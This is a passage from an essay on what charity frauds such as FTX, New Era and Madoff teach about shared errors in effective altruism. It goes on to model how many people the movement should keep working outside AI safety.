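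A rabbi interviewed in PBS's *Jewish Reaction to Madoff Scandal* thought many victims had felt that a fellow Jew would never defraud them. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) compared American communities that had been more and less exposed to Madoff's fraud, and concluded that the loss of trust had spread through social networks. In exposed communities, residents withdrew money from investment advisers and put more in banks, and advisers were more likely to close. This is better evidence that a scandal can do harm through lost trust than anything from FTX, because the study has a comparison group. It also suggests that a scandal can hurt people in the same line of work who had nothing to do with it.

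Victims eventually recovered much of what they had lost, but too late to help a grantee that needed to pay salaries in January 2009. The court-appointed Madoff Trustee (2026) has recovered about $15.5 billion. By May 2014, his first four distributions had returned 46% of each customer's approved claim, and the seventeenth, in February 2026, brought the total to about 73%. A separate government fund has paid out $4.3 billion, and its 40,930 recipients have recovered almost 94% of their losses (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department's 10th Distribution Brings Total Provided to Over $4.3B*). About half of the fund came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, whose foundation had been one of the first to close.

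Neither fraud gave evangelicals a reason to doubt missionary work or Jewish donors a reason to doubt Jewish education. Their charities had trusted the wrong person with money. The charities could fix that mistake, for example by spreading their investments, and keep doing the same work.

### How often such failures happen

FTX, New Era and Madoff show that trust and losses can spread quickly through a close-knit community, and they give some idea of how much damage follows. They provide almost no evidence of how often this happens, because people study them because they went wrong, and nobody has a matching count of communities that relied on a trusted donor or money manager who turned out to be honest.

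A single movement's history doesn't help much in estimating the risk that a large donor collapses, either. Suppose a movement has relied on large donors for ten donor-years, and one of them has collapsed. A standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A movement could reasonably ignore a risk at the lower end, but at the upper end it should expect to lose a donor every two or three years.

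Even a precise figure would measure only the risk of losing a donor. Counting frauds cannot show how likely a community is to have ranked its causes wrongly.

### From trusting a donor to ranking AI risk

A shared mistake about AI could still spread much as trust in Bankman-Fried did. Members get much of their career advice from the same advisers and forum that influenced their views of FTX. If most of a person's colleagues have already chosen AI safety, an information cascade can form around that choice too.

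An anonymous group of effective altruists wrote in early 2023 that many members probably agreed with much of their criticism of the movement but feared losing jobs, grants and access to its events. When readers asked for examples, the group replied that there would be few, because frightened people don't publish. The reply is fair but makes the claim very hard to test. If the claim is true, it matters for work on AI risk as much as for dealings with donors, since a researcher who thinks the risk is exaggerated may need a grant from someone who doesn't.

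*How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) argues that longtermism's aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects was worthwhile before the collapse and still is. This seems right about the cause itself, because FTX's missing customer deposits are not evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

It doesn't fully answer the argument, though. People who ranked AI first mainly because respected people did have learned that those people can all be wrong together, so they should be somewhat less confident. Anyone who reached that ranking by studying the evidence herself has little reason to change her mind.

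The economist Tyler Cowen went further, pointing out that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund's own existence. He said this made him more sceptical of their ability to predict existential risks, which are more complex and distant. Members replied that forecasting whether AI could take over the world is very different from forecasting whether a company will fail. One added that Cowen had not predicted FTX's collapse either, though he could have made money by doing so.

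The more likely good forecasters were to spot the fraud, the more missing it should lower trust in the movement's leaders. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that these leaders are good judges of existential risk. If good judges would have missed the fraud 90% of the time and poor judges 95% of the time, missing it lowers that chance only to 49%. If good judges would have missed it only half the time, and poor judges still 95% of the time, the chance falls to 34%. Professional investors and the forecasters on Metaculus also missed it, so the smaller change seems closer to the truth.

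Another difference is that FTX's executives hid its accounts, while most arguments about AI risk are public. Critics with no ties to the movement can attack those arguments, so a shared error about AI would have to survive their criticism.

A mistaken ranking of causes could also last much longer. FTX's customers learned the truth within days of asking for their money back, but there is no such test for this kind of mistake. If 20 years pass without an AI catastrophe, safety work may have prevented one, or the danger may have been small all along. Five hundred people working on the wrong problem would lose 1,000 years of work between them if they found out after two years, and 10,000 if they found out after 20.

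The delay weakens the comparison with FTX, which offers no evidence about how a slow error begins or ends. It also makes such an error more damaging, which is a reason to hedge regardless of FTX. On the other hand, people who slowly lose confidence in a field can leave it a few at a time, whereas the Future Fund's grantees all needed new funding in the same month.

The community could also make a mistake by moving people out of AI safety, because if the danger then proved real, there might not be time to bring them back.

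### How far to spread careers

Even if effective altruists could all be wrong about AI, they shouldn't necessarily spread their careers across fields much more widely than they already do. That depends on how quickly the benefit of adding people to one field declines.

Suppose 1,000 people divide themselves between AI safety and pandemic prevention, and the good done in each field grows with the square root of the number of people in it, so that four times as many people do twice as much good. Suppose also that a group of any given size would do twice as much good in AI safety as in pandemic prevention. The best division is then 800 people in AI safety and 200 in pandemic prevention. If the FTX collapse leads them to lower their estimate from twice as much good to 1.8 times as much, the best number for AI safety falls to about 764. Moving 36 people to pandemic prevention would then increase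 the total good by about 0.1%, which is probably less than the cost of retraining them.

If the two fields are equally valuable, the 800/200 division does about 5% less good than the best possible division, but putting all 1,000 people into AI does 29% less. Even if AI is twice as valuable, putting everyone into it does 11% less good than the 800/200 division. This is a good case for keeping some people in other fields, and it doesn't depend on what happened at FTX. The case for moving many more people out of AI is much weaker once a reasonable number already work elsewhere.

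The square root makes the first few people in a field especially valuable, which isn't always realistic. A new field may need enough people to train beginners and check one another's work before it achieves much. If that takes 40 people, a group of 120 could bring three fields to that size or six fields to half of it. This was a stronger reason to concentrate on AI safety when very few people worked on it than it is now, when funders expect to spend over a billion dollars a year on it. The same reasoning now favours sending groups of people to a few promising smaller fields rather than spreading individuals across many.

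A few thousand people who concentrate on a neglected problem may make the world's efforts more varied, even as their own community becomes less so. Governments, universities and other charities already employ far more people on health, poverty and climate change than effective altruism could. When the anonymous critics proposed wide-ranging reforms, one reader objected that the movement would end up much like left-wing environmentalism, which people can already join and which has far more money.

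Individuals have little reason to provide this kind of insurance on their own. A biologist who stays in pandemic prevention preserves skills that everyone would need if priorities changed, but she alone gives up the colleagues, grants and job offers she could have had in AI safety. Most members could agree that more people should work outside AI while each had good reason to leave that to someone else. A funder could offset some of that loss by paying people to stay in less popular fields, but Good Ventures did the opposite in 2024 when it withdrew from several small causes.

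Some people accepted FTX's lesson for funding without extending it to careers. In *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, Lewars wanted more large donors but didn't think existing ones should necessarily diversify their investments, because keeping a large stake in one company can greatly increase what a donor eventually gives. One could similarly argue that experienced AI researchers may do the most good where they are, while new recruits go into other fields.

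Diversifying careers changes what work gets done, which is a good reason to treat careers differently from money. A project that finds a second donor can continue the same work, although fundraising may take time and money, but a researcher who leaves AI safety for pandemic prevention has to stop one kind of work to do the other. During the discussion of Murphy's proposal to diversify funding, Larks asked how large a gift from a new donor would have to be to equal another $100 from a charity's main donor. Anyone who wants careers to spread could answer a similar question about how much less good a job outside AI could do and still be worth taking as insurance.

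Murphy extended his idea slightly beyond money, suggesting that evaluators could also look at the variety of people, organisations and research directions within a cause. More variety would protect AI safety against a shared mistake about which research is promising, without anyone having to leave the field. But it wouldn't help if the mistake was ranking AI too high among causes.

Another option is to pay a few people to check what everyone else takes for granted. After the collapse, one forum user said that many people they knew were studying AI to help reduce its risks, but nobody had mentioned wanting to study FTX's finances. A second user thought that even a 1% chance of such a scandal would have justified one person working on it full-time. A sceptic replied that the movement faces many 1% risks, and asked who would leave their job to watch them all.

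That objection is a good reason not to watch every risk, but it doesn't rule out watching the few that could harm almost everyone. If five of the 800 people in the example left AI safety for this work, the field would lose less than 1% of its staff. Two or three of them could examine the largest donors, and the others could look for the best reasons to think the community has overrated AI risk. Their salaries should come from someone who would keep paying them even if they found such reasons.
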